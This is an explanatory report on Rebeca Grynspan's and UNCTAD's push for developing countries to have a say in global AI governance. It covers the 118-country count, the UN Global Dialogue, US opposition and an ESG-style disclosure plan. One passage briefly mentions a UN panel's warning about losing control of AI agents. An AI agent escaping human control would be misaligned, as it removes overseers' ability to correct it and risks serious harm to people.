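# Rebeca Grynspan's call for AI governance that includes developing countries

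## Who is Rebeca Grynspan, and what is she asking for?

Rebeca Grynspan is an economist and former vice-president of Costa Rica. She heads UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which studies those subjects and advises developing countries on them. Since 2025 she and UNCTAD have argued that a small group of mostly rich countries is writing the rules for artificial intelligence without most developing countries. She also ran for UN Secretary-General in 2026, and by early December she led the field but had not won.

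Those rules are usually called AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, agreements and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. Grynspan's complaint is mainly about international governance. UNCTAD counts 118 countries that belong to none of seven major AI initiatives. Most of these countries are in the Global South, meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

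### An economist at the head of an advisory body

Grynspan comes to AI from finance and trade. At her hearing before the General Assembly in April 2026, she said her political career began in Costa Rica's finance ministry during the debt crisis of Latin America's "lost decade", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Interactive dialogue with Ms. Rebeca Grynspan Mayufis*. She later became Associate Administrator of the UN Development Programme and then ran the Ibero-American General Secretariat, which organises cooperation among Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries. The achievement she mentions most often is helping to negotiate the 2022 agreements that let grain leave the Black Sea during the war in Ukraine.

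Grynspan stepped aside from UNCTAD to campaign. Her last working day was Friday 27 February, and Costa Rica nominated her on 3 March, according to Arab News' *Costa Rica's Grynspan pledges reform in bid for UN chief job* (2026). In her answers for PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026), she gave ethics, trust, integrity and credibility as her reasons for stepping aside. Her leave seems to have ended by the autumn, since a photo caption in Al-Monitor's *Grynspan leads latest straw poll for UN chief* (2026) describes her speaking as UNCTAD's Secretary-General at the World Investment Forum in Doha on 25 October.

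UNCTAD publishes research, reviews countries' technology policies, helps governments digitise their customs offices, and brings ministers and officials together. It cannot pass a law, fine a company or make a government sign an agreement. So when it proposes that AI companies open themselves to scrutiny, or that states share computing power, governments and companies have to decide whether to do it.

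### The argument, step by step

UNCTAD makes the full case in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025: Inclusive Artificial Intelligence for Development*, published in April 2025. Grynspan signed the foreword, which makes only general points: technology brings growth but does not distribute it fairly by itself, and countries should "co-create a global artificial intelligence framework". The detailed reasoning and specific proposals are UNCTAD's.

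UNCTAD first points out that AI crosses borders. Anyone can copy software or use it from abroad. If a bank in Nairobi screened loan applicants with a model trained by a Californian company, Kenya could easily enforce its laws against the bank but not against the company. UNCTAD adds that a few multinational companies largely control the technology and are unlikely to put benefits to society ahead of profit without outside oversight. It concludes that governments have to steer the technology.

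UNCTAD says little about why a small government cannot do this alone, leaving the reader to infer the reasons. To enforce rules on a foreign AI company, a state needs officials who can examine the company's systems and a market the company would hate to lose. The European Union has both, but a country of five million people may have neither, and a company that dislikes its rules can stop selling there. Such a country gains leverage only by acting with others or by taking part in the meetings where larger states make decisions.

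UNCTAD is more explicit about what these countries could lose. Many have built their exports on cheap labour, and technology that replaces workers erodes that advantage. UNCTAD's figures are more mixed, though. Drawing on work by economists at the International Monetary Fund, it calculates that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies but only 26% in low-income ones. However, a larger share of the affected jobs in low-income countries could be automated. AI could automate 18% of all jobs there and make workers more productive in 8%, compared with 33% and 27% in advanced economies. UNCTAD also thinks that generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, might assist more workers than it replaces, particularly in low- and middle-income countries.

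Developing countries supply the AI industry too. Workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines label data for training AI models, and African mines produce much of the cobalt used in electronics. In April, Grynspan told southern African delegates that the world needs their countries' natural resources for its new technologies, and that adding more value to what they produce would bring good jobs.

There is some support for the conclusion that rules made without these countries will miss their problems. According to UNCTAD, international discussion has moved from general principles towards managing the risks of the most advanced AI systems, which hardly any developing country builds. A government whose hospitals lack a reliable internet connection has a different priority. But rules made without these countries do not necessarily harm them, and a safety standard that ministers settle in Seoul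 may well protect a user in Lusaka who had no say in it. The argument therefore depends on the narrower claim that a seat would let these governments put other subjects on the agenda.

### The figures behind it

UNCTAD's headline forecast is that the AI market will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. UNCTAD compiled the forecast from online market-research reports, and it measures sales revenue. In October 2025, Grynspan told ministers that the market would multiply 25-fold in the next ten years, adding trillions to world GDP. This was imprecise. The forecast's ten years began in 2023, and revenue is not the same as GDP because one company's sales are often another company's costs.

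In 2022, 100 companies carried out 40% of the world's business-funded research and development. This is the figure most open to misreading, because it covers every industry, including carmakers and drug companies as well as Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. About half of the 100 companies had their headquarters in the United States and around 13% in China, and no other developing country had a company on the list. Figures on computing power are more relevant to AI. UNCTAD found that the United States had about a third of the world's top 500 supercomputers and more than half of their combined performance.

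At the end of 2024, Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft each had a market value above $3 trillion, which UNCTAD compared with Africa's GDP. UNCTAD warned in a footnote that the comparison is only illustrative, because market value is measured at one point in time and GDP over a year. Grynspan used the comparison in her speech without the warning.

Developing countries also lag in planning. UNCTAD reported in a press summary, *AI's $4.8 trillion future*, that fewer than a third of them had an AI strategy. The data stop at the end of 2023, when about two thirds of developed countries had one. The least developed countries, the poorest group in the UN's classification, accounted for 6 of the world's 89 strategies. All of these figures are now two to four years old, a long time in this industry.

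### From the 2025 speech to the 2026 vision

Grynspan made the case herself on 21 October 2025 in Geneva, at UNCTAD16, the sixteenth conference of UNCTAD's member states. Her short speech, Grynspan (2025), in *UNCTAD16 ministerial roundtable*, covers the widening divides and how to close them. She argued that the technology does people no good until it spreads. She illustrated the divides with a farmer who could use AI weather forecasts but has no connection, a small manufacturer who cannot afford the technology, and a hospital that needs basic infrastructure before AI can help with diagnosis.

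Grynspan called for each country to have a concrete plan for infrastructure, data and skills. Internationally, she asked for common data frameworks, a voice for developing countries in setting standards, and the shared computing facility that UNCTAD proposes. She did not mention UNCTAD's plan for public disclosure by AI companies.

On 11 May 2026, Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs published Grynspan's vision as a candidate. *A New Vision for the United Nations* (Grynspan, 2026) puts peace first and reform of the organisation second, and discusses AI mainly in its third part, on the future. She writes that AI is moving faster than any technology in history, that the UN must work with the people at its leading edge, and that "we must accelerate its diffusion" so that digital divides do not grow. She sees the UN's task as making sure humanity benefits from the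 future, not controlling it or trying to "slow it down". She also wants the UN itself to use AI to spot conflicts early and target its help better.

She already wanted to spread AI faster in the Geneva speech, so she has not reversed her position. But she now leaves out nearly everything about who makes the rules. She does not mention the absent countries or any of UNCTAD's main AI proposals, which are company disclosure, a shared facility, an open-source programme and South–South cooperation (cooperation among developing countries). Her only comment on the UN's existing work on AI is that it "has begun to address these issues".

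The statement may omit these proposals because it covers the whole United Nations in a few pages, and a candidate is not running on her agency's research programme. She may also have wanted to avoid upsetting the United States and China, which are home to most of the leading AI companies and can each veto her candidacy. At least one of the missing proposals would have been awkward beside the new language, because UNCTAD's disclosure plan ends in penalties and possible restrictions on deploying AI, which would slow deployment down. Nobody can tell from the text whether she dropped these ideas or just left them out.

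### What she said about AI as a candidate

The General Assembly hearing in April lasted nearly three hours, and AI came up only in her opening statement. She listed its arrival among the great changes of the time and said that an algorithm from one country reshapes lives in every other. No delegation asked her about it. The Group of 77 and China, the African Group and the least developed countries, which together speak for most of the Global South, asked about debt, development money, Security Council reform and jobs in the UN Secretariat. They may still be unhappy with their place in AI governance, but they used their few minutes to raise other issues.

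She had a direct question on 9 June, at a debate in Geneva before an audience of 500 that GWL Voices' *UN Secretary-General race gathers pace at candidate debate in Geneva* (2026) describes. How should the UN give all countries a meaningful voice in the rules for AI, when a few states and companies make most of the decisions? As reported in The Diplomatic Insight's *Three Women Are in Line to Lead the UN*, Grynspan backed the Secretary-General's advisory and scientific bodies on AI and then made three points:

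- Developers must build ethics into AI from the outset.
- The digital divide is a development problem and governments must treat it as one.
- Countries urgently need to cooperate on disinformation, cybersecurity and autonomous lethal weapons.

These are probably the "three priorities for AI governance" mentioned in 1 for 8 Billion's *Policy Profile*, a set of assessments by NGOs that campaign over how the UN picks its leader. The profile confirms the point about the digital divide. A second account of the debate, Kanth (2026), in *UN*, confirms the points about disinformation, cybersecurity and weapons, but credits a rival candidate, Michelle Bachelet of Chile, with the idea of building human rights into algorithms from the start. The point about ethics therefore rests on one report. Grynspan does not say in either account how the absent countries would get their voice.

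At a televised town hall on 23 July, the moderators asked all six candidates what a Secretary-General should do about powerful private companies. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *UN Town Hall*, Grynspan answered with "polylateralism", by which she meant including companies, scientists and civil society in discussions along with governments. She praised the scientific work on AI convened by the current Secretary-General. Another candidate, Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana, called in the same round for the UN's 193 members to agree on a framework for governing AI.

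The development section of the 1 for 8 Billion profile, written by the Center for Policy Dialogue and Southern Voice, finds that Grynspan has not addressed how AI may shape development. That criticism fits her campaign but not her Geneva speech, which was almost entirely about that subject. Jérôme Crettol's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General*, published in Envoy, focuses less on regulation than on whether the UN can use AI in its own offices. He credits her with having used it at UNCTAD while cutting a fifth of the posts, and doubts only whether the method would scale. Crettol runs a company that makes AI tools for diplomats, so he has an interest in the next Secretary-General being judged on the UN's own use of AI.

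The harshest criticism of Grynspan is that she has turned UNCTAD from a champion of developing countries into an agency that serves rich countries and international business. Kanth attributes this accusation to several trade envoys from developing countries, but quotes none of them by name. If many governments in the Global South believe it, it weakens her as their advocate on AI and other issues. However, anonymous accusations made during a contested election are thin evidence, and another contributor to the 1 for 8 Billion profile rates her development agenda the strongest of any candidate's.

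### The race, and the proposals

To become Secretary-General, a candidate needs nine votes on the 15-member Security Council and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The General Assembly then appoints the candidate. The Council tests support in secret straw polls, and it held the tenth on 30 November 2026. Leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) gave Grynspan 11 votes in favour and 4 against, the best score of any candidate. Two of the four votes against her came from permanent members, either of which could block her with a veto. The Council does not disclose how each member voted, so there is no way to know whether her views on AI played any part.

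Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had 8 votes in favour and 5 against, but The Straits Times' *Nusseibeh gains ground but UN chief race remains deadlocked* (2026) reported that the number of permanent members opposing her had fallen from three to one. The Council still had no agreement as of 4 December. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group said in ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) that most diplomats were looking at Grynspan and Nusseibeh, though he thought the standoff could bring in new candidates. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December, and some diplomats speculate about a caretaker.

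The proposals on AI belong to UNCTAD and do not depend on who wins. They are:

- a larger role for the UN in AI governance
- public disclosure by AI companies
- a shared international computing facility
- open data and open-source AI
- a global hub for AI skills and technology transfer
- more South–South cooperation

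## Which 118 countries are missing, and can the UN bring them in?

The 118 countries, nearly all of them in the Global South, are missing from seven initiatives that other governments set up outside the UN between 2019 and 2024. Most of the 118 have since attended a UN meeting on AI governance, but it produced no binding rules, and the United States rejects global governance of AI.

### Where the count comes from

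The figure first appeared in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had formed the expert group a year earlier to propose international arrangements for AI. The group chose seven cross-regional initiatives and gave each country one point for every initiative it was party to. A country counted as a party if it had co-signed the relevant document or, for the Council of Europe's AI treaty, belonged to the group that drafted it. Membership of the European Union or the African Union did not earn a country a point, according to the Advisory Body's presentation slides.

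The UN Advisory Body named only the seven countries with the maximum score. Applying its rule gives these scores for Costa Rica, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the least developed countries.

| Initiative | What it is | Costa Rica | Kenya | DR Congo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Standards from a club of mostly rich countries, open to others | 1 | 0 | 0 |
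| G20 AI Principles (2019) | Principles agreed among large economies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Council of Europe drafting group (2022–2024) | Negotiators of the first binding treaty on AI | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Global Partnership on AI declaration (2022) | Statement by a partnership for research on responsible AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G7 statement on the Hiroshima AI Process (2023) | Seven rich democracies' approach to advanced AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
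| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Statement on AI risks from a summit in Britain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Follow-up from a summit in South Korea | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **2** | **2** | **0** |

In Africa, 48 of 54 countries are party to nothing on the list. The exceptions are Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. Rwanda and Senegal are among the least developed countries, so poverty alone does not put a country in the 118. In the UN's Asia-Pacific group, 44 of 54 countries are party to nothing on the list, as are 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Belarus is the only such country in Eastern Europe, and the group that includes Western Europe has none.

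Only the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) are part of all seven initiatives. No other country could be, because one of the initiatives is the G7's own statement.

### How much the figure proves

The biggest problem with the count is that it leaves out the UN's own texts. The UN Advisory Body acknowledged in a footnote that it had excluded three: two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 and the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. Nearly every government took part in adopting these, so hardly any country would score 0 if they counted.

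That qualification had already disappeared by 2024, when a UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* described the 118 as missing altogether. The next April, UNCTAD announced that "118 countries lack representation in AI governance", and a UN news story about UNCTAD's report described them as "missing from global AI governance discussions altogether". This is false as worded, since the same countries had been discussing AI at UNESCO and in the General Assembly. UNCTAD's full report is more careful, because it says the countries are party to none of the seven and describes the UN's own texts a few pages later.

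The count also depends on which initiatives are included. Andorra, Monaco and San Marino are not major AI powers, and they stay off the list of missing countries only because they belong to the Council of Europe. UNCTAD is also unclear about what it is counting, since its summary table replaces the G7 statement with the Hiroshima Friends Group, a larger group of supporting countries. Counting that group would probably have brought the total below 118.

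A signature is also a poor measure of influence. The host of a summit usually drafts most of the declaration beforehand, so Kenya's two points are little evidence of how much it shaped the Bletchley or Seoul texts. An absence also doesn't necessarily mean that a country was shut out. The UN Advisory Body noted that countries outside the original groups can sign up to the OECD principles, the Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe treaty, though it doubted that this would widen participation fast enough. Some governments may have had more urgent things to do.

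Even so, there is good reason to look outside the UN, because the states that lead in AI have done much of their coordinating elsewhere. The Council of Europe produced the first legally binding AI treaty, and the Seoul summit proposed an international network of institutes to test AI for safety. The UN Advisory Body found 29 documents from the UN and related organisations on AI in specific fields, none of them binding. Most of the seven initiatives are also voluntary, so they differ from the UN's work more in who took part than in legal force.

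The best evidence of exclusion in the UN Advisory Body's report is its list of several topics that matter to particular regions but are seldom on the major initiatives' agendas: the governance of training data, access to computing power, building skills, discrimination against marginalised groups, and AI in armed conflict. This list supports Grynspan's complaint more directly than the count of missing countries does, because it suggests that the missing governments would have discussed different topics.

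### Is it still 118?

The count only runs to May 2024, and there does not appear to be a newer one. UNCTAD was still using it in October 2025, when eTrade for all, the digital trade partnership it leads, repeated it alongside Grynspan's remark that AI's effect depends partly on "whose voices shape the rules".

Fewer than 118 countries would be missing today. Cambodia, Djibouti and Morocco, which all score 0 on the original list, signed the declaration from the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. China also signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Only 75 countries scored above 0 in 2024, so some of the 118 must have endorsed it.

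Governments have also formed new groups. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, which had 24 signatories by June 2026. Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama joined that month. China is setting up a rival World AI Cooperation Organization. The Hiroshima process, one of the original seven initiatives, has become slightly less prominent, since the G7 leaders did not mention it in the texts of their June summit. A new count would therefore need a new list of initiatives, and its result would depend heavily on which ones were included.

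### The case for the UN

The UN Advisory Body mainly argued that every state already belongs to the UN, so none has to wait for an invitation. It added that international law, including human rights law, gives governments a common starting point even when they disagree about AI. It also argued that partial groups undermine their own aims, because if some countries forbid a dangerous use of AI, developers can move to countries that allow it. A ban will hold only if all governments accept it and someone monitors compliance. The Advisory Body conceded that small groups make sense early on, while governments are still experimenting.

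Its other argument is that separate groups may write rules that clash, and a small foreign ministry cannot send experts to every group. The South Centre, a policy institute that belongs to developing countries, made a similar complaint in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). It said that governments discuss AI in many forums with overlapping agendas, and that some outcomes have pushed developing countries' priorities aside.

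This argument is weaker than the one about membership. The UN's own work on AI is fragmented, and the UN Advisory Body found that none of the UN's many agencies covers the whole subject. A new UN forum also leaves the existing ones in place. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, officials who follow AI had a G7 summit, three UN events in Geneva and a Chinese conference in Shanghai to attend.

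### What the UN has set up

In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which promised a new scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on how both would work, and the General Assembly approved the result by consensus in August 2025. At the launch in New York a month later, Guterres presented the dialogue as a complement to the work of the OECD and the G7.

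The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from all the UN's regions, who serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Its preliminary report, published in July 2026, estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The report also finds that the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while methods for controlling the agents lagged behind. Its main point about developing countries is that they have less capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as less access to it.

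The panel's co-chairs left policy recommendations to politicians because they thought making them would politicise the evidence. The assessment is still useful to a government with few AI specialists, because neither a company nor a rival state wrote it.

The politicians met at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reports that Guterres told the opening session that every country had a seat at the table and that 193 nations were taking part. The UN's official page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, puts attendance at 163 countries. Even the lower figure is a large change. If all 75 countries that scored above 0 in the 2024 count attended, at least 88 of the 163 delegations must have come from the 118, assuming that all of them represented UN members. El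 Salvador, which scored 0, co-chaired the meeting with Estonia. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, more than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations also took part.

The governments did not negotiate an agreement. The co-chairs instead summarised four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

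- AI could do much for development if countries build the capacity to use it and weigh its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide who benefits, and closing them takes sustained investment.
- Developers and governments must respect human rights, and protect children in particular, at every stage.
- No single government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

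Hardly any government would object to these, and they don't commit anyone to spending money or changing a law. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) had asked for commitments backed by finance and measurable progress. According to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Setting the Scene*, Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador and co-chair, said at the opening that taking part effectively requires much more than being in the room, including skills, infrastructure and money.

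The preparations offer some support for the claim that a seat changes the agenda, though so far the change is in what governments discuss. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. One of the meeting's four themes was the AI divide, which the Bletchley and Seoul summits had treated as secondary to risk.

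### What developing countries asked for in September 2026

No delegation asked Grynspan about AI at her hearing in April. At the General Assembly's debate in September, 128 delegations raised it, up from five in the debate four years earlier, according to Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired this year's debate (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

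Many of these countries have made the same argument as Grynspan. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every state should have the chance to shape the rules, because AI will affect them all. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing. The Congolese prime minister and South Africa's foreign minister both linked AI to their countries' minerals, which give them something to bargain with. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

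They agreed much less about what the rules should be. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from across the developing world. Turkey wanted a UN convention on AI. India stressed each nation's right to build its own models and set its own strategy. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance. Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow down the most advanced AI but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

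Governments in the Global South broadly want access, skills and a say, but they are not united behind stricter rules. If they got that say, some would use it to loosen the rules that others want. That would make a strong global agreement harder to reach, but the case for including them still holds because it is about fairness and about problems that others overlook.

### Too slow, too weak, and opposed by Washington

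The UN took almost 22 months to go from promising a dialogue to holding the first meeting. At the rate the Scientific Panel reported, the length of task that AI agents could handle would have doubled three to five times in that period. The next session is not until May 2027. The Scientific Panel can move faster than the diplomats. In September, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, it issued a brief on AI agents and the risk of losing control of them. The panel warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, according to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*.

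The UN also has no direct power over companies. Governments can write a treaty, but each must then pass and enforce its own laws. Guterres can only ask AI developers to act, as he did in July with a child safety pledge and an initiative on disclosing environmental effects. Company leaders do say they want international rules. At the Security Council on 23 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Neither offered to let the UN enforce anything, and both spoke mainly about the dangers of advanced systems, which are not the first priority of most developing countries.

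American opposition is the most serious obstacle. The United States was alone in pushing back when the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stated the official position in New Delhi in February 2026: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He also accused the Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

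Developing countries should take Kratsios's argument seriously. He says that governance must be local because needs differ, and that a focus on speculative risks shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy. He wants them to adopt good American technology quickly and adapt it to their own languages and data. To help, he announced new programmes to finance purchases, support local companies and send technical volunteers. For a country without computing power, this offer may be worth more than a seat in Geneva. But the United States would decide who can buy the technology and on what terms. In July, after Washington had held up the release of an Anthropic model, some Pax Silica members were already seeking reassurance that they would keep their access to American AI.

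The American position is also less absolute than it sounds. The United States let the resolution creating the Global Dialogue pass by consensus and sent a White House adviser to Geneva. In June it signed a joint statement on AI with 34 other countries. It will sign international texts that promote AI and commit it to little, but refuses those that might lead to outside control.

The other permanent members of the Security Council are friendlier to the UN, within limits. In the September meeting, France urged states to write rules together in the UN, and China called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, and wanted dialogue to be only between governments and by consensus. Consensus would let any one government block a decision.

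How much this matters depends on what the UN is trying to do. Binding limits on the most powerful AI systems would mean little without the United States, which holds three quarters of the computing power. Training officials, sharing evidence and making national rules compatible need American help much less. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. This would fall far short of the global framework that Grynspan and UNCTAD have called for, but it would still give the 118 countries a regular place to be heard.

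Even that place is not secure, because Guterres, who has pushed for it harder than anyone, is about to leave office. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), who campaign for AI policy based on human rights, call keeping up the momentum a key task for his successor. The General Assembly gave the Scientific Panel a three-year term, but it has authorised only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

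## How would public disclosure hold AI companies to account?

The UN cannot regulate AI companies itself, so UNCTAD wants them to publish enough about their systems for others to judge. It calls this a public disclosure mechanism and models it on ESG reporting, in which companies report on environmental, social and governance matters. Research on ESG suggests that disclosure can change what companies do when they all measure the same thing, such as carbon emissions. Disclosure has achieved much less on matters that are harder to measure.

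This proposal comes from UNCTAD's texts. Grynspan does not appear to have argued for it herself, in her Geneva speech, her vision as a candidate or elsewhere. UNCTAD repeated it in a June 2025 policy brief, *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence*, as a way to turn global commitments into concrete results.

### What companies would have to do

UNCTAD argues that companies do most of the leading research on AI but publish little of it. Corporate researchers contributed only 3.8% of academic papers on AI in 2023. UNCTAD proposes these steps:

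1. Companies assess how a system affects the environment, employment, human rights, safety and inclusion, both before and after they deploy it.
2. They publish how the system makes decisions, how they collect and manage data, and what they do to keep it fair.
3. Auditors check the assessments and reports, and a certificate shows that the company meets ethical and transparency standards.
4. Reporting starts as voluntary and becomes mandatory once the standards are well developed.
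5. Companies that fail to comply face fines or limits on deploying particular systems.

Many stock exchanges already apply a "comply or explain" rule to environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting. A listed company must either publish the information or say publicly why it can't. UNCTAD thinks similar oversight could support mandatory AI reporting. The rule is lenient, because a company can satisfy it with an excuse unless investors or customers object. It also doesn't cover unlisted companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026.

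UNCTAD worries about the burden of disclosure on small firms. A large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff, but a small one may have to take the money from product development. UNCTAD therefore says small firms may need support, particularly in developing countries, though it does not say who would provide it. Without that support, disclosure rules meant to restrain large companies could give them an advantage over smaller competitors.

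UNCTAD also does not say who would choose and pay the auditors, or which authority would impose the fines. These gaps are important because an auditor who depends on an AI company for fees has a reason to be lenient, and fines require a government that can collect them.

### An illustration: credit scoring in Malawi

Suppose a Californian company sells lenders in Malawi an AI system that uses mobile-phone records to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The company and all the figures here are invented.

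Before the launch, the company would test the system on past loans in Malawi and publish the results. It might find that the system would have rejected 10% of the men who repaid their loans but 25% of the women who did, perhaps because many women share a relative's phone. The company would also have to estimate how many loan officers might lose their jobs.

The company would then publish a description of the system, including which phone records it uses, how long it keeps them and how an applicant can challenge a decision. An independent auditor would repeat the test on loans the company had not selected, and a certification body would decide whether the system met the standard. A year later, the company would publish what had happened to applicants.

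Malawi's central bank could not easily fine the company, but it could use the reports to supervise the country's lenders. It could compare the system with a rival's, order lenders to have a person review rejected applications, or stop them using the system until the gap narrowed. To do this, it would need figures for Malawian borrowers, since a global average would be nearly useless, and staff with the time and training to read the reports.

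### What ESG reporting has achieved

The best-known problem with ESG is that rating agencies disagree about which companies are good. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major agencies' scores for the same 924 companies, using 2014 data. The correlation between two agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement. Credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will default, have a correlation of 0.99 across agencies.

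To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to agencies measuring the same subject differently, such as judging labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of court cases. They attributed 38% to agencies covering different subjects, and only 6% to agencies giving the same subjects different weights. They also found that an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others.

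AI auditors would have the same difficulty with fairness. The imaginary system in Malawi could look fair because it approved 60% of both men and women. But if the women who applied were more likely to repay than the men, it could still reject a far larger share of the reliable women than of the reliable men. Two auditors could therefore measure the system correctly and disagree about whether it should pass.

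However, *Aggregate Confusion* is about ratings, and part of the problem with them is that companies have had wide discretion over what to report. Berg and colleagues suggest that regulators harmonise disclosure to give raters more reliable data. Their findings therefore support UNCTAD's call for common standards, but cast doubt on how informative a single certificate could be.

The evidence on whether reporting changes conduct is mixed. Since 2013, Britain has required its listed companies to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies' European plants with those of listed companies elsewhere in Europe. The British companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their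 gross margins. Anyone could already look up each plant's emissions in a public register, so apparently just putting the total where investors would see it helped.

Emissions reporting in the United States shows how companies can get around a disclosure rule. Since 2010, the country has made large industrial sites report their emissions for publication. Tomar (2023) found that sites cut emissions by 7.9% after the data came out, apparently because they could compare themselves with their peers. Measurement without publication seemed to have no effect. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) reports that power plants covered by the rule cut their emission rates by 7%, but that some owners shifted production to smaller, exempt plants. In the later journal version of that research, Yang, Muller and Liang found no reduction across whole companies. An AI company could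 similarly move a doubtful product to a subsidiary too small to report.

Broader reporting has a weaker record. From 2017, a European Union directive required large companies to report on the environment, employees, human rights and bribery. Charl de Villiers and colleagues studied companies from 2009 to 2020 and found no meaningful improvement in social and environmental performance, either over time or compared with American companies. In *When climate reporting fails to create impact* (University of Auckland, 2024), de Villiers suggests that vague guidelines, missing audit requirements and weak penalties may partly explain this.

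Downar and colleagues suggest that carbon is different because emissions have agreed units and boundaries, so outsiders can check them and compare companies. Labour practices have no such agreed measure. UNCTAD's list for AI includes electricity and water use, which resemble carbon, and inclusion and human rights, which are closer to labour practices. A regulator would probably learn more from a few specific figures, such as the share of reliable borrowers that a system rejects, than from a long statement about values.

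Even rules that work can lose political support. The EU used to require sustainability reports from companies that met any two of three tests: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover or €25 million in assets, as Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* explains. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) limits the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. It also drops a plan for stricter audit standards and lets companies leave out trade secrets. The higher size limits and the trade-secret exemption would be damaging in a law on AI, because a few hundred people can build a system that millions use, and the company may want to keep secret how that system makes decisions.

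American investors have also lost interest in ESG and environmental funds, which took in about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025, according to *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026). AI disclosure would be weak if it relied on the same investors to punish bad companies.

Imperfect disclosure is still worth having. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG ratings contain useful information even though raters disagree. They oppose standardising the ratings because that would lock in a flawed measure that companies would learn to manipulate. This suggests that governments should standardise the facts that AI companies publish and leave others to debate how to rate the companies. Many regulators in developing countries know little more about a foreign AI system than its seller tells them, so even a partial audited report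 would give them a starting point.

### The disclosure rules that already exist

By 2026, there were several disclosure schemes for AI, but only some of them were compulsory. These are the closest to UNCTAD's proposal.

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report, and to whom | Penalty |
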